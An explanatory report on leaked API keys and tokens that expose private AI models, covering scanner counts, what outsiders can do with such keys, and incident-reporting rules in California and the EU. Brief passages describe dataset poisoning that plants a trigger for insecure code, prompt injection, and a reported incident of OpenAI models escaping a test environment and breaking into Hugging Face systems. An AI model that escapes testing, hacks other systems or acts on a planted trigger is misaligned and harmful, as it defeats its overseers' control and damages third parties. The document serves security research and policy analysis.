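Almost half of Wiz's attempts to report a leak either failed to reach the company or received no reply. Many companies had no official channel for such reports. Others did not respond or did not fix the problem. LangChain and ElevenLabs fixed their leaks promptly, and Wiz also lists the unnamed company with the 1,000 private models as a positive example.

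Wiz's results look much worse than Lasso's, where well-known companies had revoked their tokens within a day. Part of the difference may be in the reporting, since Lasso says that many owners acted quickly but not what share did. Lasso was also better placed to get tokens revoked, because it could look up each owner's email address and because all the tokens came from Hugging Face, which could revoke them even if no owner replied. Wiz had found keys for many different services and had to approach each company separately.

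The failure rate is a share of reports, not companies, so it does not mean that half of the leaking companies ignored Wiz. It also does not show how many keys kept working, because an engineer could have revoked a key without telling Wiz, much as xAI did with GitGuardian over the March key. But some of the secrets probably stayed live after Wiz tried to report them, even though the companies had plenty of money and technical skill. Wiz values the companies with leaks at more than $400 billion combined.

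### Rates and reach

Lasso's method can't show what share of organisations on Hugging Face were exposed through leaked tokens. Lasso reached 723 organisations this way but did not count those whose members had leaked nothing, so 723 could be a large or a tiny share of the total. The method also can't show which companies are careless, because a company with thousands of staff on the site is more likely to have at least one leaked token than a company with five.

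Lasso measured the tokens' reach well because it looked up what every working token could open. It did not publish how many tokens opened at least one private model, or how many of those models belonged to AI companies. With those two counts, its data would be the best available on how often a leaked token matters.

By contrast, Wiz chose its companies before it knew which of them had leaked anything, so it can report the share that had. But that share, 65%, counts any company with at least one working leaked secret, whether or not the secret opens private models. The published results show that at least one company had leaked access to private models, but not whether any others had.

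The 65% is not an annual rate either, because Wiz searched years of old commits and counted every secret that still worked, whenever it was published. A company that leaked one key in 2021 and never revoked it would count the same as one that leaked a key every month, and a company that leaked often but revoked its keys quickly might not count at all. The figure therefore depends on both how often companies leak secrets and how promptly they revoke them. The same is true of Lasso's count of 1,681 tokens.

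Combining the two searches, for example by multiplying Wiz's 65% by the share of Lasso's tokens that could write to an organisation, would produce a figure that means very little. Lasso's tokens came from all kinds of Hugging Face users, including students and hobbyists, while Wiz's secrets came from people connected to a few dozen AI companies and were often not Hugging Face tokens. Write access is also the wrong thing to count, because an outsider needs only read access to download a private model.

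A better study would search the companies on Wiz's list and check every working key it found the way Lasso did. Wiz must have run a similar check on at least one token, since it knew about the 1,000 private models. If it also checked the others, it could answer much of the question by publishing one more number.

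## What an outsider can do with a leaked key

A leaked key's permissions determine what an outsider can do with it. The xAI keys let outsiders query private models, while some of the Hugging Face tokens that Lasso and Wiz found gave access to the model files. Four kinds of access matter most for a private model, and a single key or token can grant several of them.

| Access | What the outsider gains | What limits it | Case from 2025 |
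|---|---|---|---|
| Querying a private model | Answers from an unreleased model, at the owner's expense | The key's scope, rate limits, logs, a suspicious bill | xAI's two leaked keys |
| Downloading its weights | A permanent copy to run, study and retrain | The token's scope, download logs, the cost of hardware to run the model | A token for about 1,000 private models at one AI company |
| Changing stored models or datasets | Influence over everyone who uses the files afterwards | Write permission, saved earlier versions, checks by users | A token in the code of LLaVA-NeXT |
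| Reading training records | Training data, settings and results | The key's scope, what the team chose to record | Weights & Biases keys at the company with the 1,000 models |

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. Logs can reveal misuse, but only if someone reads them. Cost does little to deter the outsider because the owner pays, but an unexpected bill may alert the owner.

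### Asking questions

A model's answers can be valuable even without its weights. An outsider can send the model a large number of questions and use the answers to train another model to imitate it, a method known as distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models, using thousands of fake accounts and millions of questions.

A leaked key could save an imitator the trouble of creating accounts. If the key allowed 60 requests a minute, someone who used it constantly for 59 days, the time between GitGuardian's first alert and its email to xAI, could collect about five million answers. That much traffic would probably show up in the owner's bill. The copy would also be imperfect, because it would learn only from those answers and would have to be built on a fairly capable model. And since anyone can pay to use a company's released models,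 the leak helps an imitator only if the private model is better or different, and only by that much.

A model's answers can also contain parts of its fine-tuning data. A company usually fine-tunes a model on a fairly small set of examples, often several times over, and the model may memorise some of them. An outsider can type the likely opening of a document and see how the model continues it. In tests that Stanford researchers published in January 2026, xAI's Grok 3 reproduced long passages of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word.

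The novel is an easy case because copies and quotations of it are widely available online and the researchers could check the output against the book. Someone looking for SpaceX documents would have neither advantage, and might not be able to tell a real memo from one the model made up. Caturegli told KrebsOnSecurity that the models accessible with the March key were "likely trained on proprietary data" and might reveal details of development work at Musk's companies. That was an inference, and nobody has published a document recovered this way.

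The private model may also lack the safeguards of the released version. Companies train their public chatbots to refuse some requests, and often add filters that check the questions and answers. Some also keep a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without refusing, so that testers can find out what the model can do. Under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (European Commission, 2025), testers should get the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only one, and the company should protect that access because of the security risk.

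The harm an unguarded model could do depends on its abilities. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of California's AI law, notes that AI models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. A helpful-only version of such a model, which never refused requests, would be far more useful to a criminal than xAI's research build from 2024. There is no evidence that either xAI key gave access to a helpful-only model.

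### Taking a copy

Revoking a leaked key stops an outsider from sending the model more questions, but it doesn't take back weights they have already downloaded. With the weights, they can question the model without rate limits or logs, train it to stop refusing requests, or publish it for anyone to use.

An outsider can download a large model over an ordinary internet connection. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which would take a little over three hours to download at 100 megabits per second. Running the model is harder because it needs expensive hardware, although an outsider can rent that by the hour. The largest models need much more hardware.

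An ordinary API key does not let an outsider download the model's files. Companies can also limit how much data leaves through any one connection to an unreleased model, as the EU code recommends. The limit hardly affects the model's answers, which are short, but it makes it slow to copy out files of a hundred gigabytes or more.

The best recent evidence for this kind of access is the token Wiz reported in 2025, which opened about 1,000 private models. Wiz did not describe the models or report that any outsider had downloaded them. If any of them was an important unreleased model, this leak was potentially worse than either of xAI's, because revoking the token would not have recovered a copy that someone had already downloaded.

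### Changing a model, and the "tweak" claim

After the March leak, Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's chief marketing officer, told KrebsOnSecurity that an attacker could use the access "to tweak the (LLM) model to serve their purposes". If "tweak" means changing the model itself, nothing published about the key supports her claim.

The server uses a hosted model's weights to answer a question but does not alter them. An outsider can write instructions that change how the model answers their own request, but the next user gets the same model as before. If Winqwist meant only that outsiders can change the answers they themselves receive, she was right.

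The outsider would need permission to fine-tune the model or replace its files to change its weights. Neither GitGuardian nor Krebs reported that the xAI key had such permission. Fine-tuning through a company's online service usually creates a separate version under a new name and leaves the original unchanged, so it would affect other people only if someone connected a product to the new version. The outsider's text might also influence later models if the company trains them on users' requests, but this would be slow and unreliable, and the company might filter the text out.

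One of Winqwist's two other examples was prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will later read, such as a web page. An attacker with a leaked key can test such text on the model, though the key doesn't help them put it in front of a model that someone else is using. If xAI used "tweet-rejector" to filter posts on X, for instance, a spammer with the key could have tested different wordings until one got through.

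The other example was implanting code in the supply chain, meaning the software and models that other developers build on. A Hugging Face token with write permission may be enough to do this, though a key that only lets its holder query a model is not. The token's holder can replace a model with an altered one, and anyone who downloads it afterwards gets the altered version. Some older model file formats can also run hidden code on the computer that opens them.

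An outsider can also tamper with training data. The Decoder, an AI news site, lists this among the dangers Lasso identified in 2023. Someone who can edit a popular dataset could add examples that teach models to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Developers who train on the dataset may never notice, because the models otherwise behave normally.

Write access has limits too. Few of the tokens Lasso found allowed changes to an organisation's files. Hugging Face keeps earlier versions, so an owner can restore the original after tampering. Developers who have set their software to use an earlier version do not receive the change. But the owner must first notice the tampering or heed a warning from someone else. Tenable asked for a security contact about the token in LLaVA-NeXT's code on 14 April 2025 and had to ask again on 2 May.

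Winqwist's warning therefore fits a leaked write token much better than the xAI key.

### Reading training records

A service such as Weights & Biases can store the settings and results of each training run, samples of the model's answers, the training data and the model files.

An outsider who wants the training data may find direct access to it more useful than access to the model, because they can read the original documents instead of extracting fragments from the model and guessing which are real. The Weights & Biases keys that Wiz found exposed training data. A competitor could also learn from the training records which methods had worked and which had failed.

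The outsider gets only what the team chose to record, which may be just charts and settings. A key that can read records does not let anyone run the model unless the model files are stored there too. But reading is probably harder to notice than querying the model, because it adds little or nothing to the owner's bill.

### The argument from vetted staff

Some companies may be tempted to treat unreleased models as low risk, and they have a reasonable argument for doing so. People can misuse a model only if they have access to it, and before release only employees and a few chosen testers do. The company has vetted these people and can check what they do, so misuse is unlikely and strict safeguards can wait until release.

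California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, partly reflects this reasoning. Under the law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a new model available to outsiders, but not while it keeps the model to itself. But a large developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Some of that risk doesn't depend on who the users are, because a model might evade its developer's control even if every user were trustworthy.

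Once a key leaks, the company can no longer assume that only staff and chosen testers have access. Its server checks only the key, so it accepts requests from anyone who has it, not just the employee the company vetted. The leak also makes it harder for the company to check what users do, because the logs attribute the outsider's requests to someone it trusts.

Keys leak by accident, so a criminal can't count on finding one for any particular model. Many leaked keys open nothing private, and others open only old or specialised models. A criminal who wants help from an AI model can usually get it more easily from a public one. No one is known to have caused harm using a private model that a leaked key had opened.

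The lack of known harm is only weakly reassuring, because a company may not have kept its logs or may prefer not to publish what they show. Someone can also deliberately misuse a key that leaked by accident, and some thieves target keys, as in the attack on LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to many companies' models. Most leaks are probably minor, but a single leaked key to a company's most capable model, especially a version without safeguards, could do serious damage.

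Companies that sign the EU code's safety chapter commit to limiting access to unreleased models to the people and programs that need it. They also commit to multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, and to checking permissions at least every six months. A key that works for anyone without a second proof does not meet that standard. If xAI had required a second proof in 2025, a stranger could not have used either leaked key on its own.

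### Would the company have to report it in California?

Both xAI leaks came before California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law would almost certainly not require a developer to report a similar leak today.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The definition also covers loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, harm from a "catastrophic risk" (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage), and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

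A stranger who uses a leaked key to question a private model does none of these things. Even downloading all the weights of a company's best model triggers the duty only if someone is hurt or another category applies. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. That total includes the original model's training, so a version fine-tuned for a small task can qualify if it is based on a very large model.

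Amendments to the bill narrowed some types of incident "to those that actually result in harm", according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. The harm requirement for stolen weights probably came from these amendments.

The first well-known test of the threshold came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. The state said that the break-in did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A leaked key with no known victim is therefore unlikely to meet it.

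The law may become stricter. OpenAI asked California to strengthen it that August (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, the governor ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, Ziosi still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to achieve.

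Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, so a researcher who finds a leaked key could try to report it, but it would be difficult to explain why the leak counts as a critical safety incident. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The public might therefore learn little about how often leaked keys open private models, even if the duty to report were broader.

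### Would it have to report it in the EU?

The EU's rules are broader but less clear. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, an explanatory text on ai-act-law.eu, describes cases where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A leaked key doesn't fit this description well, because a person's mistake causes the leak and the leak exposes the model.

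The Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidelines on incident reporting, issued in September 2025, cover high-risk AI systems but not the duty for general-purpose models. The most detailed guide is therefore the code of practice, which is voluntary but which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the whole code. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, the relevant part here, and Meta is not on the list.

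Signatories commit to reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach" within five days of learning that their model was involved. Such breaches explicitly include the exfiltration of weights, which the European Commission defines as access to or transfer of the weights "or associated assets" from secure storage, whether by the model itself or by an unauthorised person. If a stranger used a leaked token to download one of the covered models, the company would probably have to report it even if nobody was hurt, which is the biggest difference from California.

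It is harder to say whether a company must report a leak that only let a stranger query the model. Querying does not fit the definition of exfiltration, because the weights stay in storage. However, the list of serious breaches is open-ended, and the company might have to report the leak if the stranger had obtained confidential documents through the model or used it for a cyberattack. Without such harm, the leak probably does not count as a serious incident. At most it would be a "near miss", a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. A near miss may be a reason to update the safety report that the company gives the AI Office about a model, but it does not require its own incident report.

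There is also some doubt about whether the Act covers models that are not yet on the market, which are the ones that matter here. Euronews reports in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked other organisations has raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. There is less doubt about signatories of the code, because they commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle".

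According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission wants developers to track relevant information continuously, because much of it may be gone by the time they learn of an incident. A company that has already deleted an outsider's requests may be unable to tell whether it has a serious breach to report or only a near miss.

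## Counts of leaked keys on public code sites

Lasso and Wiz each searched for leaks connected to one service or one group of companies. Security companies that scan all public code report much larger numbers. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. That total counts the strings that GitGuardian's software classified as secrets. It doesn't show how many worked, who owned them or what they opened, so it is weak evidence of how often leaks expose private models.

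### How a scanner makes a count

Suppose the settings file Ruth published has three lines. One has her API key for a well-known service, another has a database password, and the last has "YOUR-KEY-HERE", a placeholder she copied from some instructions and never filled in. A good scanner should find two secrets.

API keys are the easiest secrets to find because many services give their keys a fixed length and the same opening characters, a pattern that scanners can search for. Some keys also include a checksum, a few characters computed from the rest, which helps scanners reject made-up strings. GitGuardian calls keys with a recognizable pattern "specific" secrets because each pattern belongs to a named service. These made up 55.4% of its 2025 total.

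A password has no fixed format, so the scanner has to look for strings that seem random or that appear where a secret is likely, such as after the word "password". A machine-learning classifier helps determine whether each string is a secret. GitGuardian calls secrets of this kind "generic". They are harder to count because public code is full of random-looking strings that protect nothing, such as file fingerprints.

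GitGuardian removes placeholders and other false alarms with another machine-learning model, which analyzes the surrounding code. The company accepts that this model will also discard some doubtful cases, such as test passwords. In its internal evaluations, about 99% of the strings the model kept were real secrets. GitGuardian also excludes repositories with an abnormally high number of leaks, which often come from automated programs.

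A scanner can also check whether each string works, as Lasso did with the tokens it found. GitGuardian requires this only for detectors that tend to raise false alarms, counting a secret from those only if "its first occurrence is determined to be valid". It counts matches to its more precise patterns without checking them. If Ruth had revoked her API key before she published the file, GitGuardian would probably still have counted it. Many generic secrets can't be checked because nothing in the string shows which system it belongs to.

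### More code, more secrets

Public commits on GitHub grew by 43% in 2025, to 1.94 billion, faster than the number of leaked secrets. GitGuardian therefore found slightly fewer secrets per 1,000 commits than the year before, about 15 compared with about 16. The number of active developers rose by 33%, almost exactly the same rate as secrets. GitGuardian stresses that secrets have grown faster than the number of developers since 2021 (152% against 98%), but the increase in 2025 came almost entirely from more people writing more code.

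The totals also depend heavily on the software used to count them. For its 2026 report, GitGuardian reprocessed public code back to 2021 with an improved filter. Its original total for 2021, cited in *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025), was just over six million secrets, and the revised total is 11 million. For 2024, the total fell from 23,770,171, as cited in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), to about 21 million. Comparing the totals printed in the two editions gives a 21% rise in 2025. The 34% figure is better because it uses the same method for both years, but the revisions are a reason to trust the trend more than the totals themselves.

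GitGuardian also reports that 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored in 2025 contained at least one secret, compared with 32.2% of internal ones, which only a company's own staff are supposed to see. It says developers are less careful when they think no outsider will read the code. That is probably part of the reason, but internal repositories may also be larger and older than the average public one, and GitGuardian doesn't adjust for this.

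The internal figure matters for private models because an AI company's engineers do most of their work in internal code. Outsiders can't normally read this code, but companies sometimes leave it open by mistake. GitGuardian found thousands of company-run GitLab servers and Docker registries (stores of packaged software) that anyone could read without a password. They contained 80,000 secrets, about 10,000 of which worked.

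### Keys for AI services

GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. After allowing for the larger number of commits, the rise was about a quarter. Some of it may come from better detection. GitGuardian added 105 detectors during the year, many of them for AI services, so it now attributes some keys to an AI company that it would previously have counted as generic. GitGuardian also reprocessed its older data, which should have reduced this effect, but it describes that work as a way to remove false alarms and doesn't say whether it applied the new detectors to earlier years.

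These keys' share of all leaks is hard to determine. Dividing the published count of 1,275,105 by the total gives 4.5%. GitGuardian instead gives 3.4%, which is a share of the specific secrets only, and 4.1%, which it describes as a share of all secrets but presents in a chart of generic ones. The two groups add up to about 1.1 million keys if the 4.1% is a share of generic secrets, or about 1.7 million if it is a share of all secrets. Neither matches the published count, so the 3.4% and 4.1% are best not used.

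About 113,000 of the leaked keys were for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. GitGuardian cites them as an example of how protection lags when a new service becomes popular. Nearly all presumably belonged to customers and so could not give access to an unreleased model.

Leaks grew fastest for keys to the tools that developers connect to models. Leaks of Brave Search keys, which let programs search the web, rose by 1,255%. Leaks of Weights & Biases keys rose by 114%, while leaks of Hugging Face tokens, which are among the most important types for private models, were stable.

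Most of the working secrets in MCP configuration files were also for outside tools and data. About two-thirds of the 2,117 that GitGuardian confirmed were for Google services, PostgreSQL databases, Perplexity, Brave Search or Firecrawl, which collects text from websites. Such leaks will probably continue, because many MCP tools still need a long-lasting key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for safer ways to identify AI agents, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, which allows short-lived tokens.

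### Code written with Claude Code

GitGuardian also looked at whether AI coding tools make leaks more common. It compared commits written by people alone with commits that listed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author. Across 2025, the Claude Code commits leaked secrets at about twice the average rate for GitHub. The monthly rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, 2.4 times the human rate. By December it had fallen to 13, about the same as the human rate.

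GitGuardian's yearly rate of 3.2%, or 32 per 1,000, is inconsistent with its monthly figures because it is higher than the rate in the worst month. The gap is too large to be a rounding error. December had 2.16 million of the year's roughly 7.8 million Claude Code commits, so the other months would have had to average about 39 per 1,000 to bring the yearly rate up to 32. GitGuardian may have used different sets of commits for the two calculations. If the monthly figures are right, the yearly rate was at most 26 per 1,000, and "twice the human rate" is an upper limit.

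Larger commits could explain much of the difference. From April, Claude Code commits contained about twice as many lines as the average, which gave developers roughly twice as many chances to include a key. By the end of the year, the two groups had similar commit sizes and leak rates. GitGuardian notes that the leak rate fell around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, in late September, and suggests that better models or working habits helped. But the people using the tool must have changed too, since there were only 22 Claude Code commits in January.

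The comparison also misses AI-written code that developers commit without naming the tool. Some commits in the human group probably contain such code, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

Claude Code caused little of the rise in leaks. Its commits contained about 260,000 of the secrets found in 2025, or 0.9%, while the total rose by more than seven million.

A tool can also leak keys through the files it saves. When a user approves a command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, the tool saves the whole command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported finding 104,185 of these files in public repositories, 1,122 of which contained secrets, according to the Japanese technology site IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存* (2026). Apiiro did not test whether the secrets worked.

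Better models would not have prevented these leaks. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Apiiro saw the same behaviour with newer models, and that of 16 coding agents, only Claude Code saved the full command by default. The file grew as people used the tool. About one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of the smallest.

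Apiiro found 1,379 secrets in 1,122 settings files and another 1,160 in places such as older commits and saved conversations, for a total of 2,539. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) mistakenly gives 1,122 as the number of secrets in the settings files.

### Working keys on Gitee

Some counts include only keys that worked. Ben Zimmermann, an independent researcher, scanned 7.25 million public repositories on Gitee, a Chinese site similar to GitHub, and found 26,400 working keys. He published the results on the database company MongoDB's blog in October 2026. He ran two scanners over the full history of every repository and counted each working key once, even if it appeared in several repositories, according to The Hacker News' *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Credentials Found Exposed in Public Gitee Repositories* (2026).

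The scan found 3,170 working keys for DeepSeek, 1,489 for the Chinese AI company Zhipu and 1,348 for OpenAI. Together these make up 23% of the total, about five times the share of AI keys in GitGuardian's count. The share is probably higher mainly because Zimmermann left out everything his scanners could not test, including most passwords, though Gitee's users may well leak more AI keys too.

Gitee had about 3.6 working keys per 1,000 repositories. In earlier scans with Truffle Security's software, Marshall found 17,430 working secrets in 5.6 million GitLab repositories (3.1 per 1,000) and 6,212 in 2.6 million Bitbucket repositories (2.4 per 1,000). Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) also implies a rate of 2.4 per 1,000 for GitHub, though that scan did not cover old commits. The rates are close enough to suggest that developers make the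 same mistakes on all four sites, but they can't be used to rank the sites because the scans ran at different times and recognised different types of key.

One key Zimmermann found might have opened private models. He describes it as "an active organization-admin credential for a major enterprise AI platform", but doesn't name the platform or say what the key gave access to. It could have given control of a company's fine-tuned models, or only of its billing and user accounts.

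### Academic measurements

University researchers have also counted leaked secrets, usually on a smaller scale but with more detail about their methods. An early study, *How Bad Can It Git* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019), monitored new GitHub commits for nearly six months and examined a snapshot of 13% of open-source repositories. To avoid false alarms, it searched only for private key files and for distinctively formatted keys to 11 major platforms. It still found secrets in more than 100,000 repositories, with thousands of new secrets appearing every day. GitGuardian's total for 2025 averages about 78,000 a day, but it covers hundreds of services and includes passwords, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much leaks have grown.

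Scanners can raise many false alarms. In *Hey, Your Secrets Leaked!*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran six tools on 1.8 million files and got 709,125 possible secrets, which they reduced to 11,826 after sorting them by hand. When they tested the tools on the sorted files, Gitleaks, a popular free scanner, did best, but only 61% of the strings it reported in GitHub files were real secrets, and only 27% were across all the files.

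Counts from secret-scanning tools can be far too high if nobody checks the results. *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025) used Gitleaks on open-source Android projects and reports 803,293 generic API keys. If Gitleaks was as accurate there as on the GitHub files that Zhou and colleagues tested, about 300,000 of those were false alarms. The number may be higher, because Gitleaks is most likely to be wrong about generic keys.

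Zhou and colleagues also built a more accurate scanner and found secrets in 24.8% of 4,280 popular GitHub repositories, more than four times the share GitGuardian found among public repositories. The results don't necessarily conflict, because popular projects tend to be large and have many places where a secret could go unnoticed, whereas the average public repository is small and often abandoned. The share of repositories with a leak therefore depends mainly on which repositories the researchers choose.

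*Keys on Doormats* reports 1,748 working keys among about two million candidates on live websites. Nearly all the false alarms came from the scanner's pattern for GitHub tokens, which also matched ordinary tracking numbers. OpenAI keys have a more distinctive format, and 181 of the 1,037 OpenAI candidates worked. Most of the others were keys that their owners had revoked or replaced.

The share of secrets that work varies widely between studies:

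| Where the secrets were | Found or checked | Working | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP configuration files on GitHub (GitGuardian) | 24,008 | 2,117 | 8.8% |
| GitLab servers left open (GitGuardian) | 57,000 | about 6,800 | 12% |
| Docker registries left open (GitGuardian) | 23,000 | about 3,500 | 15% |
| OpenAI keys on websites (*Keys on Doormats*) | 1,037 | 181 | 17% |
| One company's internal code (Zhou and colleagues) | 104 | 38 | 37% |

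The figure for internal code is probably the highest because the researchers asked the company's developers about each secret, which let them confirm passwords that no outside service could test. GitGuardian doesn't say what share of its 28.65 million secrets worked. If they resemble the other samples, most did not work or could not be tested, but several million may have worked.

Scans of code also miss keys that leak elsewhere, such as in logs. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, examined 972,546 public AI applications on Hugging Face and two similar sites. They flagged 936 whose developers had kept secrets out of the code, as officially advised, but whose public logs might still have revealed them. Checks of a sample confirmed many of these leaks.

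### Who does the counting

GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked secrets, so it benefits when the problem looks large and urgent. This seems to affect the presentation more than the data. The full report shows that Claude Code's leak rate had fallen to the human level by December, but the press release (GitGuardian, 2026) leaves out the fall and says that Claude Code's commits leaked at twice the baseline rate. The release also quotes the company's chief executive on the danger of secrets on developers' laptops and on GitGuardian's tool for finding them.

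Commercial interest may also influence what a company counts. GitGuardian argues that customers should not concentrate on keys that pass a validity check, because 46% of the secrets it rates as critical have no such check. This is reasonable, since an untested database password can be very dangerous, but GitGuardian's own scoring system decides which secrets are critical, and its ability to find untestable ones is part of what it sells. Truffle Security, which sells a competing scanner, publishes counts of working keys. Each company prefers the number that suits its product. For leaks that open private models, Truffle Security's number is more useful because a key that no longer works does not give outsiders access.

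GitGuardian's figures are worth taking seriously because it explains its method and its reprocessing lowered the 2024 figure, the headline of its previous report. Its claim of 99% accuracy deserves more doubt because it comes from internal tests. Zhou and colleagues tested six tools, including GitGuardian's free scanner, ggshield, which scored no better than Gitleaks on a measure that combines false alarms with missed secrets. That doesn't disprove the claim, because a scanner that reports only likely secrets can miss many others and still be right about the ones it reports. GitGuardian also used additional filters for its yearly count.

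The academic studies are not fully independent of the industry either. Several researchers on the Zhou and Gu studies work for QI-ANXIN, a Chinese security company, and Zhou and colleagues tested rival tools against their own. *Keys on Doormats* relied on Truffle Security's scanner. Zimmermann used the same scanner and Kingfisher, which MongoDB developed for its own engineers and now gives away.

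Other researchers often repeat GitGuardian's numbers without mentioning any of this. *Agent Authenticator* attributes the 28.65 million to a "survey of public GitHub". *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* describes an earlier total more carefully, as "a vendor measurement, not a census".

### Owners and permissions

None of the large counts separates out keys that belonged to people at AI companies. The xAI key leaked in March 2025 is presumably among the 1,275,105 AI secrets in GitGuardian's total for that year, but it counts the same as a student's key with five dollars of credit. Changes in the total therefore may not reflect changes in the number of leaks from AI companies or of private models at risk.

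For its 2026 report, GitGuardian looked for developers connected to 13 consulting firms and found that they had leaked 1,834 secrets it considered critical or highly sensitive. A similar search for the leading AI companies would probably be no harder, but GitGuardian has not published one.

Checking what leaked keys open can greatly reduce the count. GitGuardian and Google compared a million leaked private keys with public records of website certificates, which prove to a browser that a site is genuine. Only 4.5% of the keys matched a trusted certificate, and only 2,600 of those certificates, about one for every 400 leaked keys, were still valid in September 2025. Nobody has published an equivalent check for AI keys and private models, and the ratio for them could be quite different.

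## How long leaked keys keep working, and what blocking and revoking achieve

The March xAI key worked for about two months after it leaked, but many leaked keys work for years. In September 2026 Truffle Security published a very large test of which leaked keys still worked, and GitGuardian has retested one group of keys over several years. Their results also help show which safeguards work.

### Half a million working keys

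Truffle Security searched The Stack v3, a collection of public code for training AI models. It contains 58 billion files from 224 million GitHub repositories, copied no later than 7 August 2025. On 27 and 28 July 2026 the researchers tried each possible key at the service that issued it, and 543,699 different keys still worked. Half had been public for more than 784 days, and a tenth for more than 6.3 years. The oldest, a database login in a web server's settings file, had been public since June 2009 (Borisov, 2026, *Over Half a Million Credentials Leaked on GitHub Remain Active*).

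The collection has no past versions of the files, so the researchers couldn't see when a key first appeared. They used the date the file last changed, or the earliest such date if a key was in several files. Some files were edited after the leak, so some keys are older than their recorded dates.

The 784 days is the median age of the leaked keys that still worked in July 2026, not the typical lifetime of a leaked key. None of those keys could be much younger than a year, because almost a year passed between the end of the copying and the test. If Ruth had revoked her key within an hour, it would not have affected the median, whereas a key that nobody revokes stays in the sample and gets older.

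The total is probably too low, because the collection has only the current version of each repository's main branch. It would have missed keys that, like Ruth's, survive only in an earlier commit. In Truffle Security's study of GitLab and Bitbucket, a third of the repositories with working secrets had keys that developers had removed from the file but not from its history.

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets on GitHub in 2025 alone, more than fifty times as many as Truffle Security found across all years. The figures are consistent because GitGuardian's total includes untested secrets, while Truffle Security counts only keys that still worked when tested about a year or more after they leaked. For some types, very few leaked tokens still work. Borisov found that The Stack v3 contained about 205,000 tokens for GitHub, Hugging Face and npm (a service for sharing JavaScript code), of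 which only 276 still worked.

Truffle Security also argues that leaks are more common than ever. It found 3.72 working keys per million files last changed in 2014, 9.54 for 2022, 11.09 for 2023 and 11.62 for the first seven months of 2025. But owners of the 2014 keys had 11 more years to revoke them than owners of the 2025 keys, so the older files would contain fewer working keys even if developers had leaked them at the same rate every year. How much of the rise this explains depends on how quickly leaked keys stop working.

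### How quickly leaked keys stop working

Each year, GitGuardian retests leaked keys that it confirmed were working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% in January 2026.

About 91% (64/70) of the keys that worked in January 2025 still worked a year later. If keys kept failing at that rate, half of the remaining ones would stop working in log(0.5)/log(0.914) ≈ 7.7 years. This estimate is rough because it uses two rounded numbers. If the exact shares were 69.5% and 64.5%, for example, the half-life would be more than nine years.

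The half-life also describes only keys that have already survived for several years. The group had lost 30% by January 2025, or about 13% a year if the leaks came evenly through 2022. Newer keys seem to disappear faster still. A chart on GitGuardian's website suggests that 23% of the keys it had confirmed in 2025 no longer worked when it retested them, although they were probably only about six months old on average. In an earlier test, Truffle Security's *Most Publicly Leaked Keys Are Never Revoked*, researchers followed newly leaked keys on GitHub for 31 days and found that developers had revoked about 25%. (The title claims too much, since a month of checks can't show that the others were never revoked.)

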